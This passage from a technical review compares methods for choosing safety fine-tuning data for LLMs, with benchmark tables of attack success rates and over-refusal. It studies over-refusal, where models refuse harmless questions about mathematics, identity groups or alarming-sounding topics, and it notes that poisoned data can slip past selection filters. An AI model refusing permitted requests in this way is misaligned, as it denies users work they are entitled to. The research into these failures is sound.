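| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 17.2% | 11.9% | 16.0% | 31.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 42.0% | 16.2% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 44.8% | 58.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 39.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% | 54.4% | 82.5% |

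LARF had the highest average in five settings and came close to GradSafe in the sixth. It needs only forward passes, so finding damaging examples did not require gradients in this test. But its lead over the gradient score ranges from under 2 points to 31, and much of the difference comes from the gradient score's poor results on Llama 3.1.

### Movement along a compliance direction

The June *DataShield* starts from the claim that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harm but become more willing to comply. It bases this on the models' hidden states, which still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning but had moved in a direction associated with compliance.

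To find that direction, they take 100 harmful requests, average the hidden states over the tokens of a compliant answer and of a refusal, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length one, is the compliance direction *v*. If *h*(*y*′) is the average hidden state of the response in the dataset and *h*(*y*) is that of the model's own response, the example's score is

*s* = (*h*(*y*′) − *h*(*y*)) · *v*

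Suppose the model's own answer has a value of 0.2 along *v* and the dataset's answer has 0.7. The score is the difference, 0.5, and training on the example should make the model more compliant. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the method uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt in place of *h*(*y*). It selects the layer where *v* most clearly separates compliant answers from refusals, which avoids LARF's repeated tests with altered weights.

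The researchers also averaged the score over whole datasets. They gave seven sources, including Alpaca and WildJailbreak, both accepting and refusing responses, and compared each average with GPT-4's rating of how compliant the responses were. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models. But accepting and refusing responses form two obvious groups, and separating them would be enough to produce a high correlation. The test also does not measure how safe a model trained on each dataset would be.

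Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples DataShield ranked riskiest had a higher average attack success rate (ASR) than those fine-tuned on LARF's in five of six settings, by 5 to 15 points. The exception was Qwen 2.5 on Alpaca, where DataShield's ASR was 1 point lower. The methods differed more clearly on the 1,000 examples ranked safest. Average ASRs were 0.2% to 9.0% with DataShield's selections, 0.2% to 12.1% with LARF's, and 1.7% to 44.4% with the gradient score's. On Alpaca, fine-tuning on the safest examples from either forward-pass method, DataShield or LARF, made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning.

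SEAL's results in this test are unusable. Its attack success rates for the riskiest and safest examples are the same to two decimal places in 16 of 18 cases, which would almost never happen with two separate groups of 1,000 examples. In all 18 cases, the figures for the safest examples also match those the LARF paper reports for the riskiest, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place.

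### Removing the riskiest examples

A developer filtering a dataset normally trains on most of it, so results from training on only the safest 1,000 examples are a poor guide to how the final model will behave. Training on examples from one extreme tests whether the score identifies those examples correctly. The success of filtering also depends on how much damage the remaining data can do, including all the examples with middling scores.

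The June DataShield paper makes this comparison. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the 20% that each method ranked riskiest. The table gives the average ASR after training on the rest.

| Model and data | No filter | GradSafe | Harmful-minus-safe gradients | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 20.0% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 8.7% |
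| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 47.9% | 44.7% | 38.0% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 54.9% | 48.1% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 22.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 73.4% | 69.6% | 63.2% | 46.1% | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The methods ranked in the same order in almost every row, and the two that use hidden states did best. But Llama 3.1's average attack success rate was still 34.1% after fine-tuning on Dolly cleaned with the best filter, compared with 9.5% before fine-tuning. The examples that remained were still harmful in combination.

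The table leaves out the Dolly results for the other two models because the published figures contain repeated values. GradSafe has identical results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Qwen's unfiltered result equals Llama 3's result after gradient filtering. The test also lacks a baseline that removes 20% of the data at random, and the researchers do not report whether the filtered models became less useful.

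The LARF paper does report both a random baseline and task scores, and its differences are much smaller. It filters code, medical and mathematics data, then measures the ASR on direct harmful requests. LARF's ASR was 2.9 points lower than that of random selection, averaged over the code and medical data for all three models and the mathematics data for the two Llama models. Neither SEAL nor the gradient score did better than random selection on average. Task accuracy hardly changed with any of the methods.

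LARF's best result on these data was a 6-point improvement over random selection, on code. In the test with the riskiest 1,000 examples, its lead was 17 to 43 points, but filtering an ordinary dataset would not produce gains that large.

### A score built from several other models

Developers have to recompute forward-pass and gradient scores for every model. Another paper named *DataShield*, published by a different group in July 2026, tries to avoid this. Like LARF, it uses hidden states, but it takes them from three models that the developer does not intend to train: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. By the definitions used here, its score is an external-model score, and so model-free in the loose sense.

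The method uses LARF's test to find the three most sensitive layers in each of these source models and joins their hidden states into one vector. It then replaces LARF's two averages with two subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions, here the 16 that best describe the hidden states of 100 refusals, or of 100 compliant answers. If the columns of *U* are those directions, the share of an example's hidden state *h* that lies within the subspace is

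φ(*h*, *U*) = ‖*UUᵀh*‖² / ‖*h*‖²

The score from one source model is φ(*h*, *U*_unsafe) − φ(*h*, *U*_safe), and the final score is the average over the three.

Suppose a hidden state is (2, 2, 1), with a squared length of 9. If the unsafe subspace covers the first two directions, it contains (4 + 4)/9 of the squared length, or 0.89. If the safe subspace covers the last two, it contains (4 + 1)/9, or 0.56. The score is the difference, 0.33. The second direction belongs to both subspaces, perhaps because all the reference requests have something in common, so its contribution cancels.

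An average can lose information that a subspace keeps. If half the compliant answers point one way along a direction and half point the other way, their average along it is zero, but the subspace still contains the direction. In the researchers' own comparison on Dolly, replacing averages with subspaces lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 19.3% to 7.6% for Qwen 3 4B and from 28.1% to 19.1% for Phi-3 Medium. With only the unsafe subspace, the rate for Qwen was 37.8%, slightly worse than the 34.6% with no filter.

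#### Results on unseen models

The researchers removed 20% of Dolly and trained four models that played no part in the scoring: Phi-3 Medium, Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested the rival methods once with scores from another model and once with scores from the model to be trained. The table shows the ASR averaged over the four models and two safety tests. SOT learns weights that bring the training data closer to a safe reference set and move it away from a harmful one.

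| Method | Scores from other models | Scores from the model to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Random removal | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| SEAL | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Harmful-minus-safe gradients | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| LARF | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| SOT | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| DataShield (July) | 14.2% | – |

DataShield outperformed the other methods even though they had access to the trained model and it did not. It also worked for much larger models. Using DataShield instead of random removal on Dolly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI from 19.3% to 9.8% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 52.1% to 32.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

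Averaging over source models helps because different models give the highest risk scores to different examples. When Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 were each used to select the riskiest 20% of Dolly, any two selections shared about 59% of their examples on average (a Jaccard index of 42%). For Alpaca, they shared about 68% (a Jaccard index of 51%). On Dolly, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 mostly flagged open questions and brainstorming, while Mistral flagged more examples of information extraction and Gemma 2 more summaries. Averaging favours examples that several models score as risky and reduces the influence of any one model. Adding a fourth source model to the three lowered the ASR on HEx-PHI only from 13.4% to 13.1%.

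DSIR's weights and Llama Guard's estimates are just as easy to reuse. The July DataShield comes closest to a reusable score that also works, because one fixed selection did well on all of the many unseen models tested. These results still need independent confirmation, partly because the reported loss of usefulness is unusually uniform for win rates judged by a language model. It is 0.4 points in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset and 0.5 in the other.

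The paper also tested a version that masks risky passages within a response instead of removing whole examples. It splits the text at punctuation and spaces, so the masks also work for models with different tokenizers. Averaged over Alpaca and Dolly, ASR was 14.9% with masking and 15.1% with removal. Li and colleagues had found a large advantage in selecting parts of examples rather than whole ones, but this comparison does not support that.

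### How much depends on who ran the test

In these studies, new methods nearly always rank first in the papers that introduce them. Baselines often do worse when competitors run them, probably because developers know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune the others. On Alpaca with Llama 3.1, for example, the examples LARF ranked riskiest led to an average ASR of 40.0% in LARF's own paper and 28.7% in the June DataShield paper. The gradient score's riskiest examples led to 8.9% and 18.8%. LARF's lead was therefore 31 points in the first study and 10 in the second, although both used the same model, dataset and three sets of requests.

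Even the results for random selection differed between papers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random examples from Dolly led to an average ASR of 44.8% in the LARF paper and 13.2% in the DataShield paper, although both averaged over three random draws. Differences in training settings are the most likely cause. Improvements over random selection can't be compared directly between papers.

Comparisons between two baselines are the most trustworthy, since the researchers had no stake in either. DSIR and SEAL are close to equal on this evidence, with SEAL slightly ahead in the medical study and DSIR ahead on most safety tests in Li and colleagues' study. LARF beat the gradient score in its own paper and both DataShield papers, although the gap in the July paper was only 2 points when both methods used the model to be trained. These results are reasonable evidence that hidden states can replace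 gradients for filtering ordinary data. They are weaker evidence about strictly model-free scores, which none of the three papers included.

In the June DataShield paper, the examples in Dolly rated riskiest had much longer responses than those rated safest, and were mostly brainstorming and open questions. The safest were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Dolly labels these categories, so a developer could remove open-ended examples, or those with the longest responses, without running any model. Bach and colleagues, however, found that the large gradients they associate with damage came mainly from tasks with short answers. Training one model on 1,000 examples chosen by category alone, and another on 1,000 chosen by length alone, would show how much of DataShield's success depends on hidden states.

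## When the selected data are unrepresentative

A selection method can lower the average ASR and still produce a training set that lacks entire types of requests. If a topic, length or style correlates with high scores, it becomes much more common in the selected data than in the pool. For instance, the filter used for SafeTulu discarded examples from two safety datasets at about twice its average rate.

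### How a cut-off removes a category

Suppose a developer has 1,000 refusals of harmful requests in five categories and can train on only 200. The reference set consists mostly of fraud prompts, so the fraud candidates have the highest average similarity to it, 0.60. The averages for cybercrime, violence, hate speech and self-harm are 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Within each category, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table compares the 200 highest-scoring examples overall with two quota selections, which take a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples from each category.

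| Category | Pool | Top 200 by similarity | Equal quota | Proportional quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 350 (35%) | 136 (68%) | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) |
| Cybercrime | 250 (25%) | 54 (27%) | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| Violence | 200 (20%) | 8 (4%) | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Hate speech | 150 (15%) | 2 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Self-harm | 50 (5%) | 0 (0%) | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Average similarity | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
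| Effective number of categories | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The categories overlap considerably, yet self-harm examples disappear from the top 200. The cut-off is a similarity of about 0.63, which is 0.3 standard deviations above the fraud average and 2.8 above the self-harm average. About 39% of fraud examples score above it, compared with 0.3% of self-harm examples. Selecting fewer examples would raise the cut-off and worsen the imbalance.

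The proportional quota takes the top fifth of each category, so it gives up little similarity, but it includes only ten self-harm examples. The equal quota must use 40 of the 50 self-harm candidates, including some with very low scores. The better quota depends on where the model fails. If it already reliably refuses requests about self-harm, ten examples may be plenty.

Like harm-category shares, quotas depend on the list of categories and don't account for variety within each category. They also can't add examples that the pool lacks.

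### Tests of quotas on safety data

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tests quotas directly. A language model sorted a pool of 2,483 safety examples into harm categories. The researchers added between 50 and 1,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The table gives the ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests, with attacks added.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal quota | Equal quota, refusals of harmful requests only |
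|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

The quota alone improved on random selection by 4 points at 150 examples, where the reported uncertainty of the random result was 3.7 points, and made almost no difference at 350. This benefit is modest, but a random sample already has roughly the same category shares as its pool, so a quota has little to correct. The benefit could be larger when a quota replaces a ranking like the one in the worked example. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* does not test that case.

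Quotas also don't make up for a poor scoring method. When the researchers filled the same quotas with the examples closest to each category's average embedding, the ASR with 1,000 examples was 8.7%, worse than with random selection.

Balancing can discard a lot of data. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes the training set for a safety classifier. The researchers balanced it by safety label and across nine types of risk, which cut it by 28%, from 1,121,574 examples to 811,897. They aimed for about 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples, and included the borderline ones so that the model would learn from ambiguous cases.

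### Selecting for coverage without favouring long prompts

Another option is to use coverage as the score instead of setting fixed quotas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of TOSS and LARF, did this in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active for any text. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as biological weapons.

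They first looked for features related to safety. If a feature is active in a share *p* of the safety prompts and a share *q* of general prompts from Alpaca, its score is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

and they kept every feature with a positive score. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4. The formula therefore favours rare but specific features over common ones.

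The method then builds the dataset one prompt at a time, always adding the one that covers the most new safety features. Long prompts activate more features, so this rule favours jailbreaks, which tend to be long. Li and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the number of new features by the number of words. After this correction, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a 212-word prompt with a single recurring theme, violent protest, ranked 18,773rd.

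They compared the rules by selecting 1,200 examples from TRIDENT, a generated safety dataset, and training a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no earlier safety training. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on four of their six tests. The clustering method groups prompts by their embeddings.

| Selection | HarmEval, direct | S-Eval, direct | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
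| Random | 1.7% | 8.0% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Clustering | 1.6% | 7.5% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Most new features | 5.8% | 9.3% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| Most new features per word | 0.6% | 6.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Without the length correction, the selection did better than random selection on jailbreaks but worse on direct requests. An average over all the tests would have hidden that loss. With the correction, it did better than random selection on all six tests. Coverage may not fully explain this, because a selection designed to cover as few features as possible also beat random selection on three of them.

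The general prompts used for comparison also affected the selection. Safety prompts often involve academic role-play, which is rare in Alpaca, so a feature for academic roles counted as related to safety. A selection rule that rewards this feature will choose some examples for their academic roles rather than their relevance to safety. Any score that compares two datasets can have this problem when the datasets differ in something besides safety.

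### Harmful requests without harmless counterparts

A safety dataset may cover every category of harm and still be one-sided if all its responses are refusals. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing three training sets of 2,400 examples each. One contained only harmful requests, another only harmless requests that look harmful, and the third had 1,200 of each.

The reported recall is 100% minus the average share of unsafe answers over six safety tests, and the reported precision is 100% minus the average over-refusal rate over five other tests. This differs from the usual definition of precision in classification, which depends on the mix of cases in the test. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

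| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 97.91% | 43.52% | 60.26% |
| Harmless requests only | 72.60% | 81.89% | 76.96% |
| Half of each | 95.62% | 72.27% | 82.32% |

The model trained only on harmful requests refused 56% of the harmless test prompts. Replacing half of its data with harmless requests cut this to 28%, while the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 4.4%.

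More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Training on a random 2,400 examples from one part of TRIDENT, which has no harmless requests, gave a precision of 47.95%. Training on all 19,000 examples raised it only to 50.84%.

Training on the balanced dataset also gave a higher F1 than training on all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak, which does include harmless requests. But that result depends on which tests are averaged. With Llama, most of the difference comes from FalseReject, an over-refusal test whose construction inspired how Li and colleagues wrote their harmless prompts. On the other four over-refusal tests, the model trained on WildJailbreak refused 23% of prompts on average, and the model trained on the balanced dataset refused 32%. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the balanced dataset still led to fewer refusals on those four tests, 18% compared with 22%.

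Small datasets take much less compute to train on. Fine-tuning took 0.99 GPU-hours with the 2,400 examples, against 11.5 for TRIDENT and 289.2 for WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak has about 109 times as many examples but took 292 times as long, so part of the gap comes from different training settings. Selection took 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, or under four minutes for 19,000 prompts, compared with 15.5 milliseconds per prompt for clustering. These figures don't include using a large commercial model to write and check the harmless half.

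#### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

The harmless examples may need to resemble the harmful ones closely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained on refusals learns to refuse the harmless parts of a request as well as the harmful ones. For example, a model trained to refuse to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents may associate filing cabinets and phrases like "explain the steps" with refusal.

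The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harmful intent, for instance as a question about how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. This produced 248 harmless examples. They then trained models on the harmful requests with refusals, plus either these 248 examples or about 22,000 from Alpaca. The table gives the results for a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been undone.

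| Test | Before training | With 22,000 from Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench), refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, ASR | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI, ASR | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

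The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test but raised the ASR somewhat. The increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where the ASR on SORRY-Bench was 25.3% with matched examples and 8.2% with Alpaca.

A weak baseline probably explains part of the gap. Refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is strange for a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusals, and the model still solved 57% of GSM8K problems when the prompt included worked examples. The weight that Xue and colleagues gave to refusals, or some other training setting, may have put Alpaca at a disadvantage.

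Their better evidence comes from varying how closely the examples matched. When they replaced the matched examples with versions that could omit one detail of the original request, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while the ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. These small differences in wording had a large effect, and counting harmless examples would not reveal them. A developer can look for this problem without the model to be trained, by using a sentence embedder to find the harmless prompt most similar to each harmful one.

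### Uniform refusals behind varied prompts

Selecting varied prompts does not make the responses more varied. Liu and colleagues measured how repetitive safety responses are, using about 100,000 responses from each of several datasets. The word frequencies in WildJailbreak's responses had an entropy of 9.2 bits, compared with 12.1 bits for general fine-tuning data. These entropies are equivalent to using about 580 and 4,200 words equally often. Distinct pairs of neighbouring words made up 4.8% of all pairs in WildJailbreak's responses and 20.5% in the general ones.

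WildGuardMix is less repetitive, with an entropy of 11.1 and 15.2% distinct pairs, so these measures could help a developer choose between sources.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different amounts of safety data. As the safety share rose from 0% to 40%, the false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%. The 63% rate with no safety data is surprisingly high, and they call the figure a "precision", so it may not be a simple share of refused prompts. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not how repetitive it was, so it can't show that the templates caused the refusals.

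To isolate the effect of the response, Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 harmful requests with different versions of the responses. They split each response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. In the table, "refused" is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused or only partly answered, and "harmful" is the share of requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct harmful requests, that the model answered.

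| Training response | Llama 3.1 8B, refused | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, refused | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 61% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
| Statement only | 52% | 2% | 44% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the request | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |
| Generic rationale | 34% | 2% | 31% | 3% |

Removing the refusal statement halved over-refusal in both models but made them comply with a few more direct harmful requests. On four jailbreak tests, the models trained only on rationales were about as safe as those trained on both parts, with average attack success rates of 20% versus 21% for Llama and 15% versus 16% for Mistral.

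The regularity of the refusal seems to matter more than its wording. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one lowered over-refusal from 61% to 45%, still well above the rate with no statement.

They also tested whether a model links refusal statements to single words. In each of five training sets, only the responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "steal", began with a refusal statement. Each model's answer rate on harmless questions containing its chosen word was 6 to 24 points lower than the rationale-only model's. The largest drop, for "money", is misleading because the other four models' answer rate on those questions was also 18 points lower. Each result comes from only 50 questions, but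 the rate fell for all five words.

These results are a problem for scores that reward typical refusals. DataRx gives higher scores to responses that resemble the average refusal, so it could favour stock phrases unless the developer rewrites the responses or limits how often the same opening appears.

### Missing groups and languages

An unbalanced dataset can also teach a model to associate groups of people with harm. An early example is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset from 2022, which contains pairs of model answers with a human judgement of which is better. In one part, people asked for help, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in the prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the provocations, while "old" and "young" appeared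 more often in the requests for help.

They trained three small models on the dataset and tested them on harmless questions about discrimination, changing only the group mentioned. The version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted some answers where the model was just confused. That would inflate the rates but doesn't obviously explain why they differ so much between groups.

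Removing every example whose prompt contained an identity term was only a partial remedy. GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. In Pythia, another model, refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. Chehbouni and colleagues did not intend the filtered dataset as an improvement. Adding harmless questions about the affected groups would be a more natural correction, and it wouldn't require discarding refusals of real abuse.

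The same imbalance could affect selection by word counts. If a developer used the provocative prompts as a DSIR reference set and the requests for help as the pool, the word "Muslim" alone would raise an example's weight. A filter based on that weight would tend to remove harmless text about Muslims.

Some gaps are already present in the candidate datasets. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) were only in English and ten were only in Chinese. Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Swedish and French had one dedicated dataset each. One dataset covered 106 languages, but it was machine-translated from English. The review covers datasets up to December 2024, so newer ones may have filled some of these gaps.

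Scores can widen a language gap. A Hindi request for malware shares almost no words with an English reference set, so n-gram scores can't capture the similarity between them. A multilingual embedder may capture it, but the developer has to check that the embedder works equally well for each language. The review also found very few datasets of natural conversations between users and models, so a selection can match its pool perfectly and still not resemble real use.

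### Imbalance in gradient-based selection

Gradient scores have the same weakness when a reference set contains several kinds of example. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LESS with reference examples from seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions. Each benchmark supplied the same number of reference examples, but the typical size of the scores differed greatly between benchmarks. When LESS chose 10% of the pool for Llama 3 8B, it chose the most examples for general knowledge, but accuracy on that benchmark was 64.7%, slightly below the 64.9% for random selection. The average over all seven benchmarks was also lower, at 44.4% compared with 44.9%.

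The length of the reference answers may be part of the cause. Among six of the seven tests, the ones with shorter answers tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.77. Among individual examples, the correlation was close to zero, so length is far from a full explanation.

Their remedy has two steps. The first puts the scores for each reference example on the same scale. If *Aᵢⱼ* is the score of candidate *i* for reference *j*, and μ*ⱼ* and σ*ⱼ* are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that reference, the new score is

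(*Aᵢⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*) / σ*ⱼ*

Suppose the scores for a phishing reference have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and those for a self-harm reference have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. On raw scores, a candidate that scores 0.014 for phishing would rank above one that scores 0.0035 for self-harm. Subtracting each reference's mean and dividing by its standard deviation changes their scores to 1 and 3, so the self-harm candidate ranks higher.

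The second step selects one example at a time, adding the candidate whose score on any one reference most exceeds the average of those already selected. This favours the references that the selection covers worst. Together, the two steps raised the average accuracy to 46.0%. The gain is small and is in ability rather than safety, but a reference set that mixes several harms has the same structure.

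The imbalance can also occur with selection methods that don't use gradients. Compared with random selection, selecting by hidden-state similarity raised the score on one coding test from 47.8% to 50.0% but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 43.9% to 39.3%. In a preliminary test, Dai and colleagues found that the same two steps also helped this method.

Gradients might help when the reference set lacks a topic, since they can link examples on unrelated subjects, as in the insecure-code experiment by Reddy and colleagues. But the results from He and colleagues depended so much on the choice of references that a developer can't rely on this.

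### Checks on the selected data

A selection score cannot verify the data chosen with it, so a developer needs checks that do not rely on that score. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that people can craft data that pass quality scores and still weaken safety.

The simplest check is to count the examples in each category before and after selection. In the worked example, a random selection of 200 would contain about ten self-harm examples, with a standard deviation of just under three, so it would be very unlikely to contain none. The same check can cover languages, identity terms, prompt lengths, response openings and the split between refusals and helpful answers. It also helps to count combinations, because separate counts would not reveal that a dataset with plenty of Hindi examples and plenty of harmless requests has no harmless requests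 in Hindi.

Nearest-neighbour coverage can reveal gaps within a category that category counts miss. Like facility location, it uses the closest selected match for each prompt in a larger set, in this case a broad comparison set. Coverage is the share of those prompts whose closest match reaches a cosine similarity threshold.

The threshold should be low enough to accept paraphrases and high enough to reject prompts that share only a general topic. The developer can set it by reading some pairs near the boundary. Ideally, the developer also uses a different embedder from the one used for selection and compares the result with random selections of the same size. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using features that a language model had labelled as safety-related. Their 1,200 selected safety prompts covered 91.7% of these features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 chosen at random.

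Coverage should be reported by category. If self-harm prompts make up 5% of the comparison set, a selection that misses all of them can still have 95% overall coverage. The comparison set also needs prompts from outside the candidate pool, such as recent attacks or requests in other languages, to reveal gaps in the pool.

Neither check shows how the model will behave, so the developer also needs to measure over-refusal by topic after a pilot fine-tune. An average can hide large differences, as with Xue and colleagues' model, which refused 1% of mathematics problems and 59% of the alarming but harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Changing one word at a time, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with identity terms, makes it easier to identify what the model is reacting to. Each topic needs enough prompts, since a refusal rate of 20% measured on 25 prompts has a standard error of 8 points.

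If refusals are concentrated in one topic, the developer can look for harmful training requests on that topic that lack close harmless counterparts, and add the missing counterparts. Deleting the harmful requests would also reduce refusals, but could make the model worse at recognising real harm.

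## What selection costs and how to combine the methods

Scoring data takes compute that a developer could otherwise spend on training or on checks such as pilot fine-tunes. Yin and Rush studied this trade-off for fine-tuning. In their version of the selection problem, scoring and training share one budget:

cost of training on the chosen examples + cost of scoring every candidate ≤ total budget

The computation needed for scoring depends on the size of the whole pool, even if the developer keeps only a few examples. The table gives estimates for a pool of about 270,000 examples, or 96 million tokens, with a 7-billion-parameter model computing the perplexities and gradients.

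| Score | Forward passes per candidate | Operations for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics (BM25) | about 0 | 10⁸ |
| Small embedder | slightly above 0 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A gradient takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, because it requires a forward pass plus a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much. LESS takes more because it also includes a short training run and uses several checkpoints.

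Computing the gradient for one example takes a forward and a backward pass, as does training on it. Computing a gradient for every candidate therefore takes as much compute as training the same model once on the entire pool. For a single run of one epoch, gradient selection can't save compute, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better model.

### Which methods won on a shared budget

Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on between 2.5% and 100% of the pool, and tested them on general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. When they counted only the compute used for training, LESS consistently chose the best data. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and the small embedder usually did better for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and LESS did better only for the 70-billion-parameter model, using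 scores computed with the 7-billion-parameter model.

They estimate that the trained model has to be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity-based selection to be worth the compute, and about ten times as large for gradient-based selection. These ratios are rough because they are extrapolated from curves fitted to the results for the two smaller models.

Reusing the gradients for several target tasks also reduces the compute per task. On the knowledge test with the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best alternatives at ten tasks and beat them at 20. For instruction following with the 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at just two tasks and beat them at five.

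None of the study's tasks measured safety, and one of its assumptions fits safety badly. The study assumes that every method reaches the same performance once the model has trained on the whole pool, so selection only gets it there sooner. But training on all of Alpaca or Dolly can make a model less safe, so a compute-heavy filter might produce a safer model than any amount of training on the unfiltered data would. The study is therefore more useful for estimating how much compute each method needs than for deciding whether a safety filter is worth that compute.

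### Larger pools

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested data selection from a pool of 5.8 million examples. Its best method, RDS+, compares the hidden states of candidates and reference examples, so it needs a forward pass. The table gives average scores over seven general tests. For the first two columns, the researchers selected data and trained a model separately for each test.

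| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Small embedder (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Larger embedder (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

LESS would have needed three gradient passes over all 5.8 million examples, so it was not run on the full pool. Among the methods other than RDS+, the small embedder, an external model, gained the most from the larger pool. The larger embedder did worse than random selection when choosing 326,000 examples, so a larger embedder does not guarantee better data.

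When Ivison and colleagues counted the compute used for scoring, RDS+ beat random selection only if it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Most safety datasets are far smaller. Their study did not analyse safety, so the threshold could be different when the aim is to avoid harmful data.

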